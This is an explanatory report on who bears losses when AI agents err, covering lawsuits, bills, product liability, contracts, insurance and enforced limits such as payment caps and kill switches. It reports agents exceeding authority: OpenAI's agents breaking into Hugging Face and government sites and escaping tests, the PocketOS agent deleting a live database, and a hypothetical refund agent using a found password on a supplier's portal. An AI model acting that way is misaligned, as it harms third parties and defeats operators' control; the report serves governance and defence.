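Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. A clerk who approves a $500 refund for a $50 kettle without looking is partly responsible for the loss if they had two minutes to review it, a screen that showed the request clearly and the authority to refuse.

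### What agent developers report

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on risks in agents for users. Eight mentioned that it can be unclear who is accountable for an agent's actions. One of them worked on a product that combined agents from several teams, which made it hard to tell which team's part had failed.

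Two developers disagreed about whether to blame the person using the agent for its mistakes. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and said the worker was to blame if it did not work well. The other said that a company would not want to fire an employee for something the agent did wrong. If the first developer's product recorded only the worker's approval, it could create the situation that Elish warns about.

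Fifteen developers described having limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One said he could make his agent's results as reproducible as possible, but anything beyond this was "basically the organization's responsibility". Another said his team had to work around a security weakness in a tool they depended on, because the team responsible for the tool did not treat the weakness as a priority. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities.

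The counts show how many developers brought up each subject in an interview of about an hour. Each interview began with three principles the developer had picked from a list of eight, so the other 27 may also have lacked clear lines of accountability. All the developers worked for one large company with an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Smaller vendors may have less formal structures, although a team of five may find it easier to agree on who is responsible for a problem.

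Organisations can assign these duties with a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each part of a project. The retailer could ask its vendor to name the owner of each component in the refund agent. It could then add its own staff to the chart, including someone who can stop payments at night.

Clear assignments of responsibility also matter to the people affected by a decision. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which responsibility is spread so widely that workers cannot understand or contest a system's decisions. The study used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for office tasks. Workers rated the plausibility of a sample of 450 at an average of 4.03 out of 5, but this score does not measure how often such things happen.

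### What an agent says and agrees to

The best-known legal case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that said the reduction was not available after travel.

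Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The decision does not make a company liable for everything its software says. If the refund agent promised $500 for a $50 kettle, the customer might struggle to show that she reasonably believed it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Dickinson Wright expects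 American courts to reach the same result, which is likely but not certain.

American law covered contracts made by software before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a party from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, but adds the condition that the agent's action must be legally attributable to that party. This condition leaves room for argument when an agent has clearly exceeded its instructions. But a retailer will probably be bound if its purchasing agent had authority to order kettles and ordered 1,000 instead of 100.

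Under the model law, an individual customer who types the wrong quantity while dealing with a company's software can sometimes cancel the order if the software gave her no chance to correct the error. A company whose agent made the mistake has no equivalent right and must rely on the general law of mistake, which often requires it to show that the other side knew or should have known about the error.

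A Singapore case suggests how hard it may be to decide what a business knew when its AI agent made a deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that it had broken its contract by doing so. The court looked at what the programmer of the party that benefited knew when he wrote the program to decide whether that party had known of the other side's mistake. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but if a language model accepts an absurd price, there may be no programmer whose thinking explains the decision.

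The word "agent" is misleading here because, in law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument. A company therefore cannot easily argue that its software exceeded its authority, as it might argue about an employee. A software vendor, however, can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that the supplier of an AI hiring system was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent.

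### Intent in computer-crime law

Laws against hacking are harder to apply. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only if a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or knowingly sent harmful code and intended the damage. One offence covers reckless damage, but only after an intentional intrusion. A company whose agent breaks into a server may have intended neither the access nor the damage. A victim whose losses reach $5,000 can bring a civil claim but must still prove the required intent.

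California's computer-crime law prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316, has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

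AB 316 bars the simplest version of the responsibility gap as a legal defence, but it does not create a new kind of liability. Someone suing the retailer for negligence would still have to show that the retailer was careless, and a plaintiff whose claim requires knowledge would still have to prove it.

### The LASST and Florida suits

A suit against OpenAI may require a court to decide how these rules fit together. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed it in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, cites AB 316 and asks the court to bar the company and its agents from unauthorised access. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

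The complaint alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a report from a small news site, the complaint cites agents' written reasoning, some of which described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". This is striking evidence of what the models produced, but OpenAI could reply that a program's text does not prove what any employee knew. If the agents are merely instruments, as the Restatement suggests, it is not obvious that a court should treat their reasoning as the company's knowledge. Evidence that staff saw earlier unauthorised access and let the tests continue would probably be stronger.

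LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, since the agents broke into another organisation's computers. It brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions but not damages and requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST claims it diverted dozens of staff hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient injury in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, but OpenAI can dispute whether LASST's work qualifies. OpenAI was still fighting the suit in early November, according to Dickinson Wright.

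The case could establish whether AB 316 helps when a law requires knowledge. It is less likely to settle how a provider and a business customer should share a loss, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June under the state's consumer-protection law and the common law. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September the state asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party.

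The original suit is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children, and OpenAI's claims about its safety. The September motion added the incidents in which agents broke into servers and government websites, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). A win for Florida could change how OpenAI develops and advertises its models, but it would not decide who pays when a retailer's agent makes a mistake. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (Hindustan Times).

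That report covers a wider suit from 12 November, in which several non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also begins with the Hugging Face incident and lists LASST among the plaintiffs' lawyers. As in the LASST case, the plaintiffs seek orders about future conduct, and the suit would not compensate a business that an agent had harmed.

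### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would address the problem of intent by extending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the companies behind an agent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate rules for the two main parties involved.

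- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

It is unclear whether the operator's rule requires the agent or its deployer to be reckless. In MeriTalk's summary it is the agent, but software has no state of mind in the usual legal sense. Hawley's own explanation, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under Hawley's wording, a court could consider familiar questions about the deployer, such as whether it gave the agent a powerful token or ignored earlier warnings. Under MeriTalk's summary, a careful deployer could be liable for conduct it had no reason to expect.

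The rule for developers could also be broad, because any capable coding agent can probably hack to some extent. Most leading developers would therefore have reason to know of the risk, and cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. The bill would not affect the refund agent's ordinary errors, since none of them involves hacking.

The proposal was still a bill in early November, and the senators will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published in December, still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

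*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes another draft, proposed in June, under which consumers' agents would owe them fiduciary duties, the strict duties that lawyers and trustees have to act in another's interest. A shopping agent supplied by an online store would have to serve the shopper rather than the store. The retailer would be affected mainly when a customer's agent asked the retailer's agent for a refund.

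### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

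This would help when a claimant has no access to the vendor's logs, or when even an expert cannot explain why a model chose a particular action. The directive also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by its later software updates.

The directive offers much less to businesses that lose money. Only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. If a defective agent deletes someone's family photographs, that person may be able to claim the cost of restoring them, but a company that loses its reservations database has no claim under the directive.

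A business can also face a claim itself if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, because it can then take on the manufacturer's liability. A retailer that only changes its agent's settings is unlikely to become liable in this way, but a company that rebuilds an agent and supplies it to consumers might. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

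In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses therefore still depend mainly on their contracts and national law.

American courts are also starting to consider AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. This early ruling did not decide whether the product was defective.

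### How contracts move losses

A contract can matter more than any of these laws when a business tries to recover money from its vendor. Dickinson Wright, a law firm that sells advice on such problems, reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest agent developers make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The firm is basically right that vendors are using contracts to shift losses to customers while lawmakers propose more liability for developers.

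Vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over a certain period, often a year. Suppose the retailer pays $60,000 a year for its refund agent, and a faulty update makes the agent decide all 2,000 cases wrongly in one day, which costs the retailer $100,000. Even if the retailer proved that the vendor broke the contract, it would recover at most $60,000. It would recover less if the contract excluded some types of loss, such as lost profits. A "solely responsible" term could prevent it from recovering anything.

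An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. If the refund agent exposed a customer's address and she sued both the retailer and the vendor for $20,000, an indemnity from the vendor would cover the retailer's losses. If the retailer had given the indemnity instead, it might have to pay the vendor's share and legal fees as well as its own. Vendors often offer indemnities for copyright claims, but these do little for a company whose agent has sent money to the wrong person.

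A contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it, so the customer could still sue the vendor, whatever the retailer had signed. The indemnity would only determine who ultimately paid. Courts may also refuse to enforce some exclusions, such as those covering deliberate misconduct.

These terms have a reasonable purpose, since a model provider may charge a few cents for output that leads to a million-dollar payment, and it cannot see every customer's credentials or checks. It would have to charge much more to insure all its customers against such losses. But customers cannot inspect the model or prevent a bad update, so a contract that makes them bear every loss removes much of the provider's financial reason to prevent those failures. A large retailer might negotiate a higher liability limit for errors caused by the provider's updates, but a small one will usually have to accept the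 standard terms or choose another supplier.

### Insurance exclusions

Businesses often insure against losses they cannot recover from suppliers, but some insurers are excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a general liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders for injuries, damage to property and certain other harms. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these harms when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion that could apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors.

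Because these exclusions are optional, a particular business's policies may not include them. The retailer would have to read its own policies, including any changes at renewal, and check whether they would cover an agent's mistakes even without the exclusions. A standard general liability policy does not pay for the retailer's own mistaken refunds, and its definition of property damage usually leaves out electronic data. A crime policy may cover theft by an employee or fraud by an outsider, but a mistaken payment by an agent may be neither.

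Cyber insurance is more likely to cover data loss and business interruption. Some policies pay only after a security failure, such as an intrusion, while others also cover accidental system failures. If an agent deletes a database using a valid token, the loss might fall under the second kind of policy but not the first.

Some insurers do cover losses from AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market. Insurers may also require a business to test its agent or limit the agent's access, which would give the business a financial reason to do so.

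### A wrong refund, a deleted database and an intrusion

The three kinds of incident put the loss on different people at first, and each faces a different obstacle in passing it on.

| Incident | Who loses first | Possible claims | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overpays a customer | The retailer | Against the customer or the vendor | The sum is too small to justify a lawsuit. |
| The agent deletes a company's live database | The company and its customers | Against the vendor, the model provider or the hosting company | Contracts limit what the company can recover. |
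| The agent breaks into another company's systems | The other company | Against the deployer, the vendor or the model provider | The victim may have to prove intent or carelessness. |

If the agent wrongly pays a refund, the retailer can usually ask for the money back, because many countries allow recovery of mistaken payments. A customer who has spent the money in good faith may have a defence. At $50 a case, the retailer will probably accept the loss, and a claim against the vendor would be worthwhile only if one fault had caused thousands of errors. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer keeps any rights she had under the sales contract and consumer law, and the retailer cannot use the agent's mistake as a defence.

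In a case like PocketOS's deleted database, a court might find that the vendor, the hosting company and the deployer all contributed to the loss. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the court assigns 40% to the vendor, 30% to the hosting company and 30% to the deployer. If the contracts cap the vendor's liability at $2,400 and the hosting company's at $6,000, the deployer recovers $8,400 and bears the other $91,600. The deployer's customers may then claim against it for their lost business, subject to the limits in its contracts with them.

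Liability is most uncertain when an agent intrudes into a third party's systems. Suppose the refund agent cannot get an answer about a faulty kettle, finds an administrator's password for the supplier's portal and uses it to approve the retailer's claim. The supplier never accepted the terms between the retailer and its vendor, so those terms do not limit what the supplier can claim from either company. A hacking claim against the retailer under current federal law would probably fail if no employee knew what the agent was doing. A negligence claim would have a better chance if the retailer had left passwords where the agent could read them, although courts in some places restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

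The supplier may also decide not to sue. Hugging Face, the most obvious potential plaintiff against OpenAI, had taken no legal action when LASST filed its suit. A victim may want to keep a commercial relationship, avoid publicity about its own security or save the cost of a case it might lose. If it does nothing, it bears the loss itself, even if it had a good legal claim.

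## Limits on an agent's authority

The refund agent in the last example could approve the retailer's claim only because the supplier's portal accepted a password the agent had found. If the portal had accepted that password only from the administrator's computer, the attempt would have failed and nobody would have had a loss to recover.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Blocking an action in the connected system is more reliable than telling an agent not to take it. ITWeb, a South African technology site, makes this point in an opinion article about a refund agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also favours controls in the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

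A model that checks another model's actions, such as Claude Code's classifier, falls between the two. The agent cannot switch off the checker, but the checker can misjudge a case. IMDA still considers such checks the best choice for some risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content.

Instructions are also the only practical way to convey the parts of a returns policy that require judgement. The retailer therefore needs instructions that explain how to decide well, along with enforced limits to contain the cost of bad decisions.

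Some limits fail when someone tries to get past them, so a business should test its limits before relying on them. IMDA describes how Knovel, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments. Its testers used seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business. For example, a user who could see only property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The retailer could similarly test its refund agent by requesting a refund just above the limit, or one to a stranger's card.

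### What each limit prevents

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent uses access that its task does not need, as at PocketOS. | Mistakes within the permitted access |
| Short-lived credentials | A thief uses an old token, or nobody removes access after a project ends. | Misuse before the token expires |
| A separate identity for each agent | Staff cannot tell which agent acted, or cannot cut it off without stopping other programs. | The harmful action itself |
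| Caps per action and in total | The agent makes one huge payment or a long series of small ones. | Losses below the caps |
| Delayed or reversible execution | Staff notice a mistake soon after the agent makes it. | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |
| Isolated backups | The agent deletes or corrupts data. | Leaked data, and changes since the last copy |
| A tested way to stop and recover | The agent continues after staff notice a problem. | Harm done before they notice |

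An agent with a separate identity has its own account instead of using an employee's login. IMDA recommends linking each identity to a person or department responsible for it and recording all identities in one central register. It also recommends preventing employees from giving an agent more access than they have themselves.

With short-lived credentials, the harness might fetch a new token every hour, so a token stolen from an old log is useless. A method called DPoP adds protection by linking the token to a secret key that the rightful program holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Short lifetimes also matter in an emergency, because some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has cancelled it. If the retailer cancels a one-hour token, such a system may keep accepting it until it expires.

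Backups are isolated only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them, unlike the ones PocketOS lost.

To stop an agent in an emergency, staff must close its program, block new actions, cancel those still waiting and find out which ones went through. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), a column from INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, warns that companies often have kill switches they have never tested under realistic conditions. It recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop an agent. If a faulty refund agent were paying out $200 every second, each minute of delay would cost $12,000.

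### Designing the refund agent's authority

Suppose that 40 of the retailer's 2,000 daily requests are for more than $200, and that these total $16,000. The other 1,960 total $84,000. The retailer could then set these rules, enforcing the first five in the payment system and the last in the harness:

1. The agent can refund only an existing order, and never more than the customer paid, counting earlier refunds.
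2. It can refund up to $200 per order without approval.
3. Its automatic refunds cannot exceed $100,000 in any 24 hours.
4. A clerk must approve any refund that takes an order's total above $200. The approval covers only that order and amount.
5. The agent cannot change payment details, so the money goes back to the card the customer used.
6. If a payment request gets no reply, the harness checks the payment records before trying again. If they do not settle the question, a clerk takes over.

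The second rule applies to each order because an agent could otherwise split a $600 refund into three payments of $200 and avoid approval. The fourth rule requires about 40 approvals a day, which take 80 minutes, while approving everything would take 67 hours. Without the fifth rule, an agent could send a refund of the correct amount to a stranger, but the rule also means that customers whose cards have expired must wait for a clerk.

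If every automatic refund is wrong, the retailer can lose $100,000 before the daily cap stops the agent. This assumes that the payment system rejects any refund that would take the total above the cap. If the system checks only whether the total has already reached the cap, one more refund of up to $200 can get through. If it processes ten refunds at once, all ten might pass that check, adding as much as $2,000 to the loss.

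The cap on each refund does not limit the total by itself, because it does not limit the number of refunds:

greatest daily loss = the smaller of (cap per refund × number of refunds) and the daily cap

At $200 each, 2,000 wrong refunds would cost $400,000. An agent stuck in a loop could cost far more if there were enough orders to refund. The table is based on an agent that pays $200 every second.

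| Limits in force | Greatest loss | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per refund | $17.28 million a day | No stopping point |
| $200 per refund and $100,000 in 24 hours | $100,000 in any 24 hours | Just over 8 minutes |
| As above, plus an hourly cap of $10,000 that locks the agent until an employee investigates | $10,000 before the lock | 50 seconds |

The 24-hour limit should apply to a rolling period. If the total reset at midnight, a fault that began a few minutes earlier could use up two days' allowance and cost $200,000 in under 17 minutes. The hourly cap allows for normal work, since the smaller refunds average $3,500 an hour, but the retailer would need to check its busiest hours before choosing a figure.

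A one-hour hold on every refund would also help. If staff noticed the fault within the hour, they could cancel all the refunds still on hold. Most customers would hardly notice the delay, because card refunds often take days.

Caps are much less effective against a slow fault. On a normal day, the agent could make $16,000 of extra wrong refunds without reaching the daily cap. If the accounts department took 30 days to notice, the loss would be $480,000. The retailer would still need to audit a sample every day. It would also need other limits for actions that do not involve payments, such as restricting the agent's emails to the address on the order.

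A cap can also stop legitimate work. If requests doubled after Christmas, the smaller refunds would total $168,000 a day. The agent would reach its cap with $68,000 unpaid, and about 1,600 customers would have to wait unless a manager raised the cap. A manager who has to do this often may set the cap so high that it offers little protection.

### What companies report about limits

IMDA's framework includes examples from companies that use such limits. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives only reference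 codes for employees, not their salaries or bank details.

A ceiling on the total would not by itself stop the agent from paying one employee too much and another too little. If base salaries total $500,000 and the ceiling is set 5% above that, a faulty run could also overpay staff by $25,000 overall without exceeding the ceiling.

Dayos, a software company, divides its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake could be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos says that replacing its old ticketing system with the agent saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

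Password resets are a questionable choice for the least supervised group. An engineer can reset a password again, but cannot take back data that an impostor copied in the meantime. Dayos audits a sample of these cases every two weeks, which may be too late to prevent the copying.

When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to a small group of its own staff, who could use them only on less critical systems and without MCP servers. It later simplified its controls because developers found the original set-up cumbersome. The strict limits evidently hindered some work, though the account includes no estimate of how much.

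These companies describe their own systems, and none reports losses before and after it introduced limits. INFORMS and ITWeb also give no data to support their recommendations. In their survey, Bilal and colleagues found a similar shortage of evidence on agents that change networks and cloud services.

A business needs data to choose the right cap, though it needs no experiment to know that a properly enforced $100,000 cap limits payments to $100,000. The retailer could apply its proposed rules to last month's 60,000 requests and count both the wrong refunds they would have stopped and the correct ones they would have delayed. It should also include its busiest month, because a cap that causes no trouble in June may stop the agent in January.

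### Official guidance

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations. The May version, which added feedback from more than 60 companies, recommends giving agents only the access they need for a limited time, introducing them gradually and keeping logs that nobody can delete. If a reviewer is unreachable or an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

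The framework is less clear about payments. It lists them among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. If every payment needed approval, the retailer's clerks would have to approve all 2,000 refunds. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and the retailer's $200 threshold is consistent with this approach. The framework also states that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale.

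In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how agents prove their identity and get permission to act. Fisher (2026) argues in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August, that agents need a strong identity foundation. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, NIST warns against lending agents an employee's login and against relying too heavily on human approval. It describes an alternative in which people approve a "flight plan" of permitted actions in advance, so that software can stop an agent that departs from it. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

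*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, October 2026) sets out ten NIST principles for managing AI agents' identities and access, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. Agents should not be able to alter the record of their actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

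On 16 October, NIST also published, with two other federal agencies, ten practices for handling incidents. These documents call AI "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but can also apply to businesses that deploy them. They cover incidents in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, but a payment caused by prompt injection would not, because the definition treats an attacker's text as an instruction. A business that recorded only incidents that meet this definition would miss many attacks.

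The practices include ways to stop agents quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that organisations should confirm they have contained a problem before letting agents resume work. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a security company's co-founder, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. All ten practices are voluntary. The law firm Pillsbury says that NIST's work on agents is not binding regulation either, but that its frameworks often influence what regulators and large customers expect.

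The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties only for certain uses. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. Businesses that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a program that assesses whether consumers may pay on credit could.

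These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to the law journal article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that the Act gives little guidance on how to turn such requirements into measurable tests. They sell audits, so they have an interest in this argument, but it holds for the duty to make oversight effective, since a clerk who can stop the system may still miss most of its errors.

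### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, names these risks in its 2026 *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents.

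Security teams use the list as an industry standard in that it gives buyers and vendors common terms and a checklist. No law requires its use, and it does not certify products. A vendor that claims to address all ten risks should still be able to say which system would reject an excessive payment.

### How far autonomy should go

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. With a less autonomous agent, developers choose the available functions and can block dangerous ones, such as sending data to outsiders. An agent that can write any code can create a function that nobody thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, because people can get useful work from agents they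 still partly control.

In 1980, computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports keeping people in charge of decisions that could be catastrophic, but it is less relevant to whether an agent should approve a $50 refund.

The paper's proposal is narrower than its title suggests. A refund agent that settled every case without supervision would not be fully autonomous under the paper's main definition, because developers wrote all its tools. Coding agents are harder to classify. The paper's table of levels lists any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include many products already on sale, but under the main definition, a coding agent that stays within fixed constraints would not be fully autonomous.

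The factual dispute is whether constraints can hold against an agent that writes its own code. The PocketOS agent exceeded its intended access, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests. In their October practices, NIST and its partners tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". These cases show that badly enforced constraints fail, but not that an agent could get past a well-tested limit in a bank's payment system, which runs on computers the agent cannot reach. Mitchell and colleagues argue from product descriptions and earlier research, so they offer no measurements that would settle the dispute.

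Others would allow more autonomy, but only in stages. Bilal and colleagues propose a contract for each level of autonomy that specifies the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must provide, the independent checks it must pass, its budget for actions and how to reverse a change. An agent would gain authority only as these safeguards became stronger. ITWeb similarly recommends starting with a narrow task and expanding the agent's role as evidence of its reliability grows. This lets a business learn from its own cases while mistakes still do little damage.

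The approach depends on whether good performance at one level predicts good performance at the next. Even at the same level, rare errors take a long time to rule out. If an agent handles n independent cases without a serious error, the business can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one refund in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, the retailer would need about 30,000 such cases. The agent would handle that many in 15 days, but checking them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours. To show a rate below one in a million, the retailer would need 3 million cases, which would take the agent about four years to handle.

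A change to the agent's model or tools could make earlier evidence unreliable before the retailer has collected enough of it. An agent that has handled thousands of $50 refunds well may still handle $5,000 refunds badly, because they attract different customers and more determined fraud. Staged autonomy is therefore better at revealing common errors than at ruling out rare disasters.

Supporters of automated checks argue that software can supervise agents faster and at a larger scale than people can. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. GovTech now lets coding agents run some commands without asking a person each time, inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do. The drug company MSD is building a system that enforces its policies while agents work, and plans to have it in place before enabling the highest levels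 of autonomy.

The argument is persuasive for errors that conflict with another reliable record. Suppose 12 of the refund agent's 20 daily errors are refunds for goods that customers never returned. Requiring a warehouse scan of the parcel before each refund would stop all 12 without using a clerk's time. It would also delay refunds to honest customers, and it would not help when the retailer does not want the item back, as with a broken kettle.

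Supporters and sceptics disagree about how many costly errors leave such a trace. To catch errors that don't, a business has to rely on the judgement of another model, which may share the agent's faults. The retailer could examine past mistakes to measure how many left a trace and how often the second model shared the agent's faults, so it doesn't have to decide on principle whether software or people review better.

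Many security engineers would say this debate distracts from work companies should already have done, such as narrowing the permissions of the token that made the PocketOS deletion possible. According to @IT, NIST's August post also builds on established standards such as OAuth.

Their case depends on whether existing tools can express the limits an agent needs, and IMDA says they often cannot. Permissions usually have a fixed scope, while an agent may need different access for each task. Current systems also have trouble when one agent works for several people with different rights, or starts other agents to do part of its work. NIST's admission that today's standards do not meet all ten principles supports IMDA's view. For a simple refund agent, however, ordinary controls can enforce almost every limit the retailer needs.

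Access controls would not prevent the agent's ordinary mistakes, because the agent is allowed to issue each $50 refund it gets wrong. At $1,000 a day, those mistakes cost $365,000 a year, more than three times what a runaway agent could pay out before the daily cap stopped it.
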